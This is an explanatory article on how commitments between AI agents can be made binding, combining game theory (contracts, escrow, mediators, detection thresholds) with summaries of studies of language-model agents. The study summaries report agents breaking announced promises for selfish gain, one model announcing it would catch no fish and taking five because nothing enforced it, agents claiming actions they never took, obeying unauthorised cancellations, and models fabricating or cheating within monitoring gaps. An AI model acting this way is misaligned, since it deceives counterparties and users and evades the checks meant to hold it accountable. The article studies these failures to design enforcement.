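# The limits of binding precommitment between AI agents

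## What makes a commitment between AI agents binding?

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It buys, books, negotiates and sends documents, usually with a language model choosing each step. When agents of different principals meet, they can often gain from making an agreement and also from breaking it. Precommitment is one way to address this problem. Before the interaction begins, an agent restricts its own later choices so that the other side can count on what it will do.

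*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as a course of action from which backing out is either impossible or costly. It calls a commitment credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. Others may therefore doubt a commitment that binds the agent, or believe in one that does not exist. In what follows, a commitment is binding if the agent cannot break it or would not profit from breaking it. A fine of 10 euros, for example, does not bind an agent that would gain 50 euros by breaking its commitment. A commitment device is any arrangement that makes a commitment binding, such as a court, a deposit or a piece of code.

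### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that agents A and B have agreed to swap datasets. Each starts with 1 point. When an agent sends its dataset, it loses 1 point and the receiver gains 2. If both send, each ends with 2. If neither sends, each keeps its 1. If only one sends, it ends with 0 and the other with 3. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses the same payoffs. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

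| | B cooperates (sends) | B defects (holds back) |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (sends)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects (holds back)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends, A gets 2 by sending and 3 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 0 by sending and 1 by holding back. Holding back earns A one point more in either case, so A does not have to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection (here, holding back) strictly dominates cooperation (sending). The same is true for B, so both hold back and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by sending.

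An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection alone rises from 2 to 3. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states that the same result holds whenever a lone defector does better than a player in mutual cooperation, who does better than one in mutual defection, who does better than a lone cooperator.

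In theory, talking first does not help the agents. Announcements that bind nobody and leave the payoffs in the table unchanged are called cheap talk. If B promises to send and A believes it, A's best reply is still to hold back and take 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that proposed cooperative AI as a field of research, points out that the players already know everything relevant about this game. Better understanding or communication cannot solve their problem, which is that they have no way to commit.

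Not every real commitment helps. If A binds itself to send regardless of what B does, and B can see this, B holds back and gets 3 while A gets 0, which is worse for A than never committing. The commitment has to be conditional. If A is bound to send if and only if B sends, B gets 2 for sending and 1 for holding back, so B sends. Dafoe and colleagues give this as the solution to the dilemma. In practice, something has to connect the two moves, because A's must depend on B's.

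### What a contract changes

A contract can make that connection with money. Suppose both agents agree that an agent that defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 2 points. This changes only the two cells of the table in which one agent defects alone.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation is the dominant choice. Both agents prefer this contract to none, since it gives each of them 2 instead of the 1 they get in the original game. The contract only moves points from one player to the other, and if both agents play sensibly, neither makes the payment. A also no longer needs to trust B, because if B defects, the payment brings A back up to 2.

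Courts and reputation back commitments between people. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that this backing has two gaps when the parties are AI agents. The law does not generally treat an agent as a legal person that can be liable for a breach, though the people behind it may be, and compensation after the fact cannot undo every harm. The paper concludes that agreements between agents need enforcement that prevents breaches and does not depend on the agent's willingness to comply.

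### Why AI agents looked like good candidates

Around 2020 several researchers argued that AI agents might be able to commit better than people can, partly because people's intentions are hidden, while a program's code is in principle open to inspection. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that classical game theory assumes players have private thoughts, whereas a computer can log every internal state of an AI system as it runs. Agents that read each other's source code can also reach cooperative equilibria that other agents cannot.

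Dafoe and colleagues also expected cryptography, trusted hardware and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it when coded conditions are met) to let people delegate increasingly elaborate commitments to machines. These could include commitments that depend on events in the world, with no central authority to enforce them. Hammond and colleagues later added that an AI system could commit to erasing private information another party reveals to it, which people cannot do because they cannot forget at will.

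The argument from readable code has held up less well than the argument from delegation. Today's systems are large learned networks, and their source code reveals little about what they will do. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, suggests that such systems could remain as opaque to each other as human brains are. Humans might even be better at making credible commitments, because they share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life and independently trained systems do not. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues still found no practical applications of agents reading each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because an agent often can query another model but not see its internals, or knows only that both come from the same company. Delegation does not require such insight, since a deposit works largely regardless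 of what the depositor is thinking.

### Four ways for software to bind an agent

Dafoe and colleagues separate "soft" devices, which penalize the unwanted action, from "hard" ones, which make it impossible, as when an invading army burns its own boats so that it cannot retreat. The first of the four devices below is soft, and the other three are closer to hard.

**Payments that depend on actions.** The contract with the payment of 2 can be written as software. An escrow or smart contract holds the agents' money and pays it out according to what each of them did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent can deploy a smart contract on a blockchain, where the other can verify it before relying on it. The contract controls only the money it holds, so an agent may still defect and pay. It also needs reliable data about what happened. Chan and colleagues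 note that a blockchain contract about the condition of a building is no use without a trustworthy source of information about the building. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs let a contract take effect only once the players have accepted it.

Agents can delegate their decisions to a **mediator**, a third party that has published in advance what it will do in every case. In the dataset swap, a suitable mediator would cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only one delegates, the mediator defects against the other, which then gets 1 at best. Delegating is also safe, because an agent that delegates alone gets exactly what it would have got by defecting itself.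 The mediator controls only the moves of agents that delegate, and the agents have to trust it to follow its plan.

In one commitment device, each principal submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input before choosing a move. The simplest such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. A principal who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider this version too fragile to be of much practical use, since agents built by different people will rarely match character for character, but there are sturdier versions. The device controls what the program outputs, but not what happens afterwards. A research agenda from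 the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing a button. The code may output "cooperate" while the robot presses the button for defecting.

**A gate that must approve each action.** Agents act on the world through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as make a payment or send a file. A gate sits between the agent and its tools and lets a call through only if the call complies with the agreement. Chan and colleagues describe oversight layers that can reject an agent's action. In the proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent must attach to each call a machine-checkable proof that it keeps to the terms. A smart contract governs what happens on its blockchain, whereas a gate can also govern bookings and documents. A gate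 controls only the actions that pass through it, and the agent can still choose among those it permits. Because a gate can only block actions, it can keep an agent from leaking a dataset but cannot make it send one. This is presumably why Ciliberto and colleagues pair theirs with an escrow that pays out when the agent proves the job complete and refunds the client if the deadline passes first.

### From joining to enforcement

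All four devices assume roughly the same sequence. The agents join the agreement, each checks that the others are bound, and then they act while the device blocks or penalizes breaches. Any of these steps can fail, and the dataset swap gives an idea of what the agents can lose when one does.

Agents join in the contracting step, where they propose, accept or reject an agreement. If B rejects the contract, the agents play the original game and both get 1. This is B's outside option, the payoff it gets if it does not join. An agent whose outside option is better than 2 has no reason to sign. Even with the payoffs used here, signing is not guaranteed. If B expects A to reject the contract, B's own signature changes nothing, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

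Each agent also needs to verify that the other is bound. Suppose A has put its money in escrow and B has only claimed to. A relies on the contract and sends its dataset. B holds back and keeps all 3 points, and A ends with 0, one point less than if nobody had proposed a contract. The order in which the agents bind themselves matters for the same reason, because an agent that goes first without conditions is exposed until the other follows. An escrow can deal with this by taking effect only when both deposits are in. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another method, modelled on nuclear disarmament, in which the players take turns giving up options and each confirms the other's last step before taking its own. In some games, however, any such schedule would give at least one player a reason to abandon it partway.

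Once the agents act, a device may turn out to cover less than the parties assumed. Its coverage is the extent to which it controls every route to a breach. Suppose the agreement also forbids reselling the data, but the software monitors only the account that B registered. B can then sell from a second account. Chan and colleagues mention a cruder escape. A developer could commit an agent to a certain action by modifying its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but the user could still shut the agent down, because the device binds the agent and not its principal.

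Enforcement comes last. A device that penalizes breaches has to detect them and have something to take. It can take only the collateral, the assets that the agents placed under its control. If B put up only half a point, defecting still leaves it with 2.5, more than the 2 it gets by keeping its word. B therefore defects, even though both agents have joined, each has checked the other's deposit, and the software has recorded everything correctly. A, having sent its dataset, ends with half a point.

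## Do AI agents keep promises that nothing enforces?

In the last example, B stood to lose half a point by cheating. If B has nothing to lose, A has only B's word, and in theory B will break it whenever it gains by doing so. But language models learn from text written by people, and people often keep promises that nobody could enforce. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents built on these models do the same.

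### Promises that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six games for three to five players. In each game, all players first announce what they will do. After seeing the announcements, each player privately chooses its move, with no penalty for departing from what it announced. The game then ends, so nobody can retaliate.

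Only one player in each game was a real model. The others were represented only by a line in its prompt giving their announcements. The prompt also contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the final payout, and a statement of what the model itself had "publicly announced". The researchers tested every strategically distinct combination of announcements, asking the model five times about each and taking its most common answer.

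On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B did this least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. The other seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were between 54% and 67%.

The announcements were not promises in the usual sense, because the researchers chose them for the models. They did this so that every model would face the same temptations, and they expect a model that breaks an assigned promise to break its own as well. That may not hold, because an agent might give less weight to words that someone else chose for it, and many of the assigned announcements were ones that no sensible player would make.

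The game Public Goods illustrates how ignoring announcements would affect the rates. Each player has 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so a player always ends up with the most tokens by keeping everything. The assigned announcements were spread evenly from 0 to 5 tokens, so an agent that ignored its announcement and kept everything would break five out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B each broke 83%. An agent that ignored its announcements in the other games too would break 50% in those with two options and about two thirds over all six games. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was 66.7% at every group size.

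For some models, the results are roughly what one would see if announcements had no influence on their moves. These models kept their announcements mainly when the announced move happened to be the most profitable one, so the average of 56.6% should not be read as agents keeping their word almost half the time. Qwen3-30B, however, kept every announcement in Public Goods, even though this lowered its own payoff.

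### Who gains from a breach

Only some breaches are betrayals. Shi and colleagues sort breaches by how they affect the agent and the group, assuming that everyone else does what they announced. The last column of the table shows how often the models committed each kind of breach, as a share of the cases where it was possible.

| Kind of breach | The agent | The group | Share of chances taken |
|---|---|---|---|
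| Win-win | gains | is no worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | is worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not gain | is better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not gain | is no better off | 19.3% |

In a fishing game, three players may each catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose one agent has announced 2 fish and the others 4 each. If it keeps its word, the total is ten and everyone loses. If it catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and still gets a fish, which is a win-win breach. If it catches none, it saves the lake but gets nothing itself, which is an altruistic breach. A breach can also be selfish. In a three-player Public Goods game, an agent that announces 5 tokens and contributes none gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the others loses 2.5.

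Breaking a promise in the dataset swap is a selfish breach, so the selfish rate matters most for agreements like it. That rate averages 38.4% but varies widely. Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill, most resemble the swap because every profitable breach in them hurts the group. In these two games, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini committed a selfish breach at essentially every opportunity.

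A breach labeled "win-win" can still hurt everyone, because the label assumes that the other players keep their word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer earns 0, and a player who stays out earns 1 if somebody else volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses 5. When two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can drop out without harming anyone if the other keeps their word. If both drop out for this reason, each has committed a "win-win" breach and everyone loses 5.

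The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 breaches. They conclude that most promise-breaking happened without stated awareness of it, and that it looks more like unreflective optimisation than deliberate deceit. Their scores support a weaker claim, since the reasoning never mentioned the announcement in 49.6% of breaches, and in another 4% mentioned it without noting any departure from it. The share with no mention ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Not mentioning the announcement is weak evidence of unawareness, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some providers filter what they show. Some of the reasoning was explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, then took five and noted that the rules contained no enforcement mechanism.

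### Promises that the agents wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents play one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round they plan privately, announce their moves one after another, and then choose their actual moves. They then see what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings go into the next round's prompt. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

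| Game | What the players face | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | They split the bill, so expensive orders cost the others | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | The lake collapses if they catch too much | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must give up a point or all lose 5 | 29% | 62% | 66% |
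| Public Goods | Contributions help the group and cost the giver | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

How often each model broke its promises depended on the game, so none can be called simply honest or dishonest. Llama's breach rate ranged from 10% to 99%, GPT-5.2's from 15% to 97%, and Claude's from 0% to 62%.

In Weakest Link, Claude's agents announced and chose the maximum effort of 5 in every round, averaging 5 points, the most the game allows. Each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort, so an agent that expects everyone else to choose 5 does best by keeping its own promise to choose 5. Announcements can be enough to coordinate agents when the announced outcome is already an equilibrium, but they are not always enough even then, since GPT-5.2's agents averaged only 0.62 points in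 the same game.

Agents that broke their announcements had usually planned to. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, about 79% of breaches followed a private plan that already differed from the announcement. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaches in the Diner's Dilemma were planned, but only 4.5% of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma were. The planning prompt may have encouraged planned breaches, because it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. The plan is also text the model generated, and may not reflect how the model chooses.

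Some agents became more honest with experience, though not necessarily more cooperative. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. By then they had stopped promising to contribute, and they earned 5.03 points each, almost exactly what players earn when nobody contributes. Claude's breach rate also fell, from 100% to 8%, but its earnings rose from 5 to 6.07, compared with 7.5 under full cooperation.

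### Breaking every promise and still cooperating

The Diner's Dilemma is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each player gets 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one player orders the expensive dish, that player gets 6.8 and each of the others gets 1.8. A player always scores more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do.

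GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements about equally often in this game, but with opposite results. GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. Llama's agents cooperated almost perfectly, ordering the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, and earned 2.99 points each. This cooperation did not make them trust each other more, and their average trust rating was 1.07 out of 5.

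A breach rate therefore does not measure failed cooperation. But Llama agents often reversed their announcements, and this did not always benefit them. In the El Farol Bar game, they announced that they would go, then all stayed home and earned nothing. Two of them could have gone and earned 10 points each.

### Groups that mix models

Llama's willingness to order the cheap dish lost it points when it played with other models. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It could have guaranteed itself at least 2 by always ordering the expensive dish. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 showed no gap, because everyone ordered the expensive dish and got about 2.

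According to Shi and colleagues, this happens because Llama acts as if the others' announcements were binding and orders the cheap dish when they announce it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. One result fits this explanation well. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcement (0.23 points among GPT-5.2 agents and -0.10 among Claude agents). If it had treated those announcements as non-binding, seeing them first should not have hurt its results.

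The groups made up only of Llama agents fit this explanation less well. Each agent in them saw the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway, so Llama may just be more willing than the other models to order the cheap dish, whatever anyone announces. Under either explanation, a developer who had tested Llama only with copies of itself would have seen near-perfect cooperation and no sign of the problem. How much a lone Llama agent loses depends on the game. In Public Goods, it earned under 0.4 points less than the others.

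### How much the setting explains

These games are small, with visible payoffs, and the prompts told every model to maximise its own payout. The rules gave the models no reason to keep their word. A model that broke an announcement was arguably following its instructions, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

However, binding commitments matter most when an agent's principal would profit from a breach, and such a principal may well give this kind of instruction.

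*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests a more realistic setting, in which agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then carry them out over time. These agents, too, violated their contracts when it was convenient. Prohibiting violations in the prompt reduced them, as did incentives based on repeated dealings, though often at a substantial loss of utility. Instructions to comply therefore help, but they give A limited assurance about B, because A normally cannot see B's instructions and B's principal can change them. The paper suggests that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives, because principals and agents could otherwise both profit from defection.

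Other benchmarks test related abilities. Tewolde and colleagues measured whether agents cooperate, not whether they keep promises, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests agents that negotiate their own terms.

Companies have also replaced most of the models in these games with stronger ones, and it is hard to guess whether those keep their promises more or less often. In the one-shot games, the larger Qwen3-235B broke its announcements nearly twice as often as the smaller Qwen3-30B. The smaller model may have kept its word partly because it is poor at arithmetic, since in Weakest Link it kept to its announcement about 95% of the time, even though a breach would usually have helped it and hurt nobody. A more capable model may notice more opportunities to gain from a breach. Two studies from October 2026 include a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but they test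 whether agents can handle promises properly, not whether they resist the temptation to break them.

### Promises that the agent cannot keep

The agents in the games could always do what they had announced, but *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that promise what they have no means to do. For example, a chatbot without a scheduling tool may reply "I will remind you tomorrow", but no reminder will come because it does not run again until the user writes to it. The paper calls a promise empty if the agent could not keep it with its tools or through the way it runs. Anyone who knows the agent's set-up can identify an empty promise from a single reply, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps it.

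The researchers gave models 293 requests, such as remembering an allergy for next time or reporting when a software test finishes. They used five set-ups. In one the agent had no tools, and in another it had basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each had the basic tools plus either scheduling, memory between sessions, or the ability to pass a request to human staff.

The tests used four fairly small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the agents had no tools and no information about how they run, 45.9% of replies failed. Most of these contained an empty promise, and in 8.7% of all replies the agent claimed to have done something it had not. A scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%. Even then, in 7.6% of the commitments that needed a tool call, the agents promised a reminder but never called the tool to set it.

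The headline figure probably overstates how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers wrote about half of the requests themselves, and these led to failures 52% of the time, compared with 26% for requests drawn from real voice-assistant commands. Their automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. Correcting for these mistaken flags alone still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%.

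GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions, and it never claimed an action it had not taken. It usually said it could not do what the user wanted. The model also judged all the replies, including its own, so the comparison needs some caution.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. Stating in the prompt what the agent can and cannot do lowered the failure rate without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%, but made no difference when the agent had a scheduler. Stricter instructions, which tied every later action to a tool call, cut failures without tools by 40.6 percentage points. With a scheduler, they also made the models refuse more requests that they could have met, by 8.8 points. Having the model rewrite each reply that the checker flagged worked best overall, although this only made the reply more honest and did not set the promised reminder. It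 cut failures by 42.5 points without tools. With a scheduler, it cut them by 12.5 points and added less than one point of refusals.

The agents in this study made their promises to human users, but an agent could mislead another agent in the same way. A penalty would at best compensate the other side, since it cannot give an agent a tool it lacks. Checking beforehand which tools the agent has would help more.

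### Promises that someone else cancels

An agent that is willing and able to keep a promise can also mishandle it by losing track of whether it owes anything. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated workplace chat. Alice asks an assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later someone calls off the booking: Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot.

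Under the paper's rule, only the person to whom the agent made the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator's policy, can release the agent from it. Rank alone does not give someone this authority. The researchers built 1,440 episodes to test this, varying the speaker, the wording, the task, the delay, and whether the prompt stated who may cancel. They ran six models and reported results on the 1,080 episodes not used for tuning.

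The models sometimes kept a promise that had been cancelled, and sometimes dropped one because someone without the authority to cancel it told them to. When the prompt did not state a policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out its promise to book a room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. Transcripts show the model acknowledging the cancellation and then booking the room a few messages later. Larger models tended to follow instructions from anyone. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after an unauthorised colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. In another test, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

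Agents also dropped promises for reasons other than obeying the wrong person. Llama 3.1 8B failed to carry out 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed to carry out 17%. Some of these failures come from one task in which the request omitted the text the assistant was supposed to post.

The two errors need different remedies. A paragraph in the prompt stating who may cancel largely stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from obeying the wrong people, and its overall accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. It did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. They did this less often when they recorded each promise in a ledger, along with the person it was owed to and whether it was still open. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of the promises that Alice or her delegate had released it from, down from 67%.

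Without a stated rule, the ledger created a new problem because the agents recorded between 42% and 85% of unauthorised messages as valid cancellations and then acted on those records. Using the rule and the ledger together worked better. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was correct in 49% of cases with the rule alone and in 83% with both. This suggests stating at the outset who may cancel an agreement between agents, and keeping a record of whether it is still in force.

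## How strong must enforcement be?

An agent that keeps its word only when doing so benefits it can still be a reliable partner, as long as it would lose more than it gains by breaking the agreement. In the dataset swap, a penalty of 2 points was enough, but only because the device caught every breach and always collected the penalty. Weaker devices need larger penalties, and some are so weak that no penalty is large enough.

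### The threshold

Suppose the contract charges an agent t points for defecting while the other cooperates, and pays them to the other agent. The device detects such a breach only with probability q. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and an average of 3 − qt by defecting. If B defects, A gets an average of qt by cooperating, because B may have to pay it, and 1 by defecting. Either way, cooperation is better only when

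q × t > 1

An agent that defects without being penalized gains 1, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) credits the general rule to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that rational people comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of a violation.

At q = 0.4, a charge of 2 comes to 0.8 on average. An agent that defects against a cooperator then expects 2.2, more than the 2 it gets by cooperating, so both defect and end with 1 each. Restoring cooperation requires a charge above 2.5.

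A larger penalty in the contract helps only if the device can collect it. If each agent has put up 2 points of collateral and the device can reach nothing else, it collects 2 whether the contract sets the penalty at 2.5 or 100. At q = 0.4, the expected loss is then at most 0.8, so no penalty clause works. The collateral has to exceed 1/q, which is 2.5 in this case.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Collateral must exceed |
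|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 |

Collateral discourages cheating but can also make honest operation more expensive, as Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent*. If tying up collateral costs an agent 10% of the collateral's value per deal, each agent in the last row of the table must spend more than the 1 point it gains from the contract.

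The supplier contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* suggest that some language models respond to this arithmetic, at least roughly. A customer and a supplier alternate payments and deliveries over eleven weeks. In one set of tests, the model's counterpart was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped trading. A model that broke the contract therefore lost the rest of the deal, which was worth less each week and nothing at the end. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the goods. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped, reasoning that forfeiting the payments was cheaper. But suppliers running on Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the contract in only 16% of games.

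People do not always follow Becker's rule. In a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, daycare centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and late pickups increased. The usual explanation is that parents came to see the fine as the price of being late. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* notes that nobody had systematically tested whether language models respond to penalties as Becker's theory predicts, so the threshold is a safer guide to the behaviour of a calculating agent than to that of any particular model.

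### Charges that hit honest agents

A device can also charge an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose it fines every defector t with probability q and every cooperator t with probability f, and nobody receives the money. Against a cooperator, A now gets 2 − ft by cooperating and 3 − qt by defecting. Against a defector, both payoffs are 2 points lower, so the comparison is the same. Cooperation is the better choice when

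(q − f) × t > 1

The agents must also prefer this arrangement to having no contract, which would give them 1 each. Honest agents now get 2 − ft, so joining is worthwhile only if ft < 1.

If q = 0.8, f = 0.2 and the fine is 2, the first product is 1.2, so the fine deters defection, and the second is 0.4, so the agents still want to join. They earn 1.6 each, compared with 2 under a device that makes no mistakes. Any fine between about 1.67 and 5 would satisfy both conditions, and the agents do best with one near the bottom of that range. If f rises to 0.4, the range disappears, because the fine would have to be above 2.5 to deter defection and below 2.5 to make joining worthwhile. No fine works if honest agents are at least half as likely to be fined as cheats are.

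Paying the money to the other agent removes much of this cost, because two honest agents wrongly pay each other about equally often. But it gives each agent a reason to make false accusations.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) implements a system of this kind and measures how often it errs. The company that operates an agent registers promises on a blockchain, such as that the agent will email only certain people, and deposits money to back each one. Software logs the agent's tool calls. A user who spots a breach files a claim and posts a bond. An independent verifier then checks the log against the promise, and the user loses the bond if the claim fails.

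On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in ordinary conversation, such as whether the user had approved an action. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record this information as structured data, detection rose to 79.8% and false positives to 7.4%. In the dataset swap, this change lowers the smallest fine that deters defection from 1.76 to 1.38. An honest agent's expected loss also falls, from 0.12 to 0.10, even though false positives are more common.

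In practice, q would probably be lower. The user has to notice the breach and file the claim, and an agent set on cheating would look for breaches that the log does not record. The system also pays out at most once per promise in each session, so after the first breach an agent can break the same promise again without triggering another payout.

Another way to protect honest agents is to ignore complaints up to a certain level. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies such a rule for model-run sellers in an online market. The rule penalises a seller only when its complaint rate exceeds the rate expected from false complaints alone by some margin. But a seller can cheat within that margin. If buyers complain about 80% of dishonest sales and 20% of honest ones, and the rule allows a complaint rate of up to 30%, a seller can cheat in one sale out of six without penalty.

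By the paper's calculations, the consumer harm a perfectly calculating seller can do rises from 0.023 to 0.088 on its scale when detection falls to 30%, and to 0.125 when the rate of false complaints quadruples to 20%. But when the researchers told actual language models to exploit the margin, the models overshot it, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed.

### Contracts that always work

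*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) shows what contracts can achieve when enforcement is perfect. The agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. As in the dataset swap, a contract only moves reward from one agent to another, depending on what happens.

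Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract. If none of the others vetoes it, the transfers happen automatically.

The main theorem covers Markov games, in which the current state and the agents' moves determine the rewards and the next state at each of many steps. If the agents can observe everything and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's strategy remains its best choice at every point the game could reach. This rules out empty threats, such as B threatening to veto a contract it would be better off accepting.

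The dataset swap shows why the theorem holds. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 4 points, and B gets 1 if it vetoes. A can propose that both cooperate, with a very large penalty for defecting, and that B give A almost 1 point. B accepts because it ends with slightly more than 1, and A gets almost 3. If A proposed anything with a lower total, it would give up points it could have kept. The result is efficient but can be very unequal, because the proposing agent can take nearly all the gain.

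The theorem needs strong assumptions. The contract must be able to depend on the full state and every agent's actions, penalties must be as large as anything an agent could gain by deviating, and no agent can break a contract it has accepted. In the threshold, these assumptions correspond to q = 1, f = 0 and unlimited collateral. For agents that see only part of what happens, Haupt and colleagues prove the weaker result that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare.

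They also tested whether learning agents find these agreements. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so agents trained separately tend to leave it to others. A contract pays an agent for cleaning, and the other agents fund the payment. In Harvest, apples grow back only where enough other apples remain, and a contract charges agents that pick from sparse patches. Agents trained with contracts earned more in total than agents trained separately without them. They ran similar tests in simple one-move games and a traffic simulation.

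An agent cannot judge a proposed contract until it has experience of playing under it, so the researchers trained the agents in two stages. The agents first practised under many different contracts, then learned to propose and accept them. The researchers also simplified the task by deciding what each contract would reward or penalise, so the agents only had to settle the amount.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose contracts in which each agent commits in advance to hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns, so nobody has to identify a breach. In the dataset swap, the share has to exceed one third to deter defection. If each agent gives 40% to the other, a lone defector keeps 1.8 of its 3 points and receives nothing, which is less than the 2 it would have had by cooperating. Somebody still has to measure the earnings and collect the share. Willis and colleagues also find that in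 some games with many players, agents may have to give away almost everything they earn before cooperation becomes the best choice.

### Charging an agent that owns nothing

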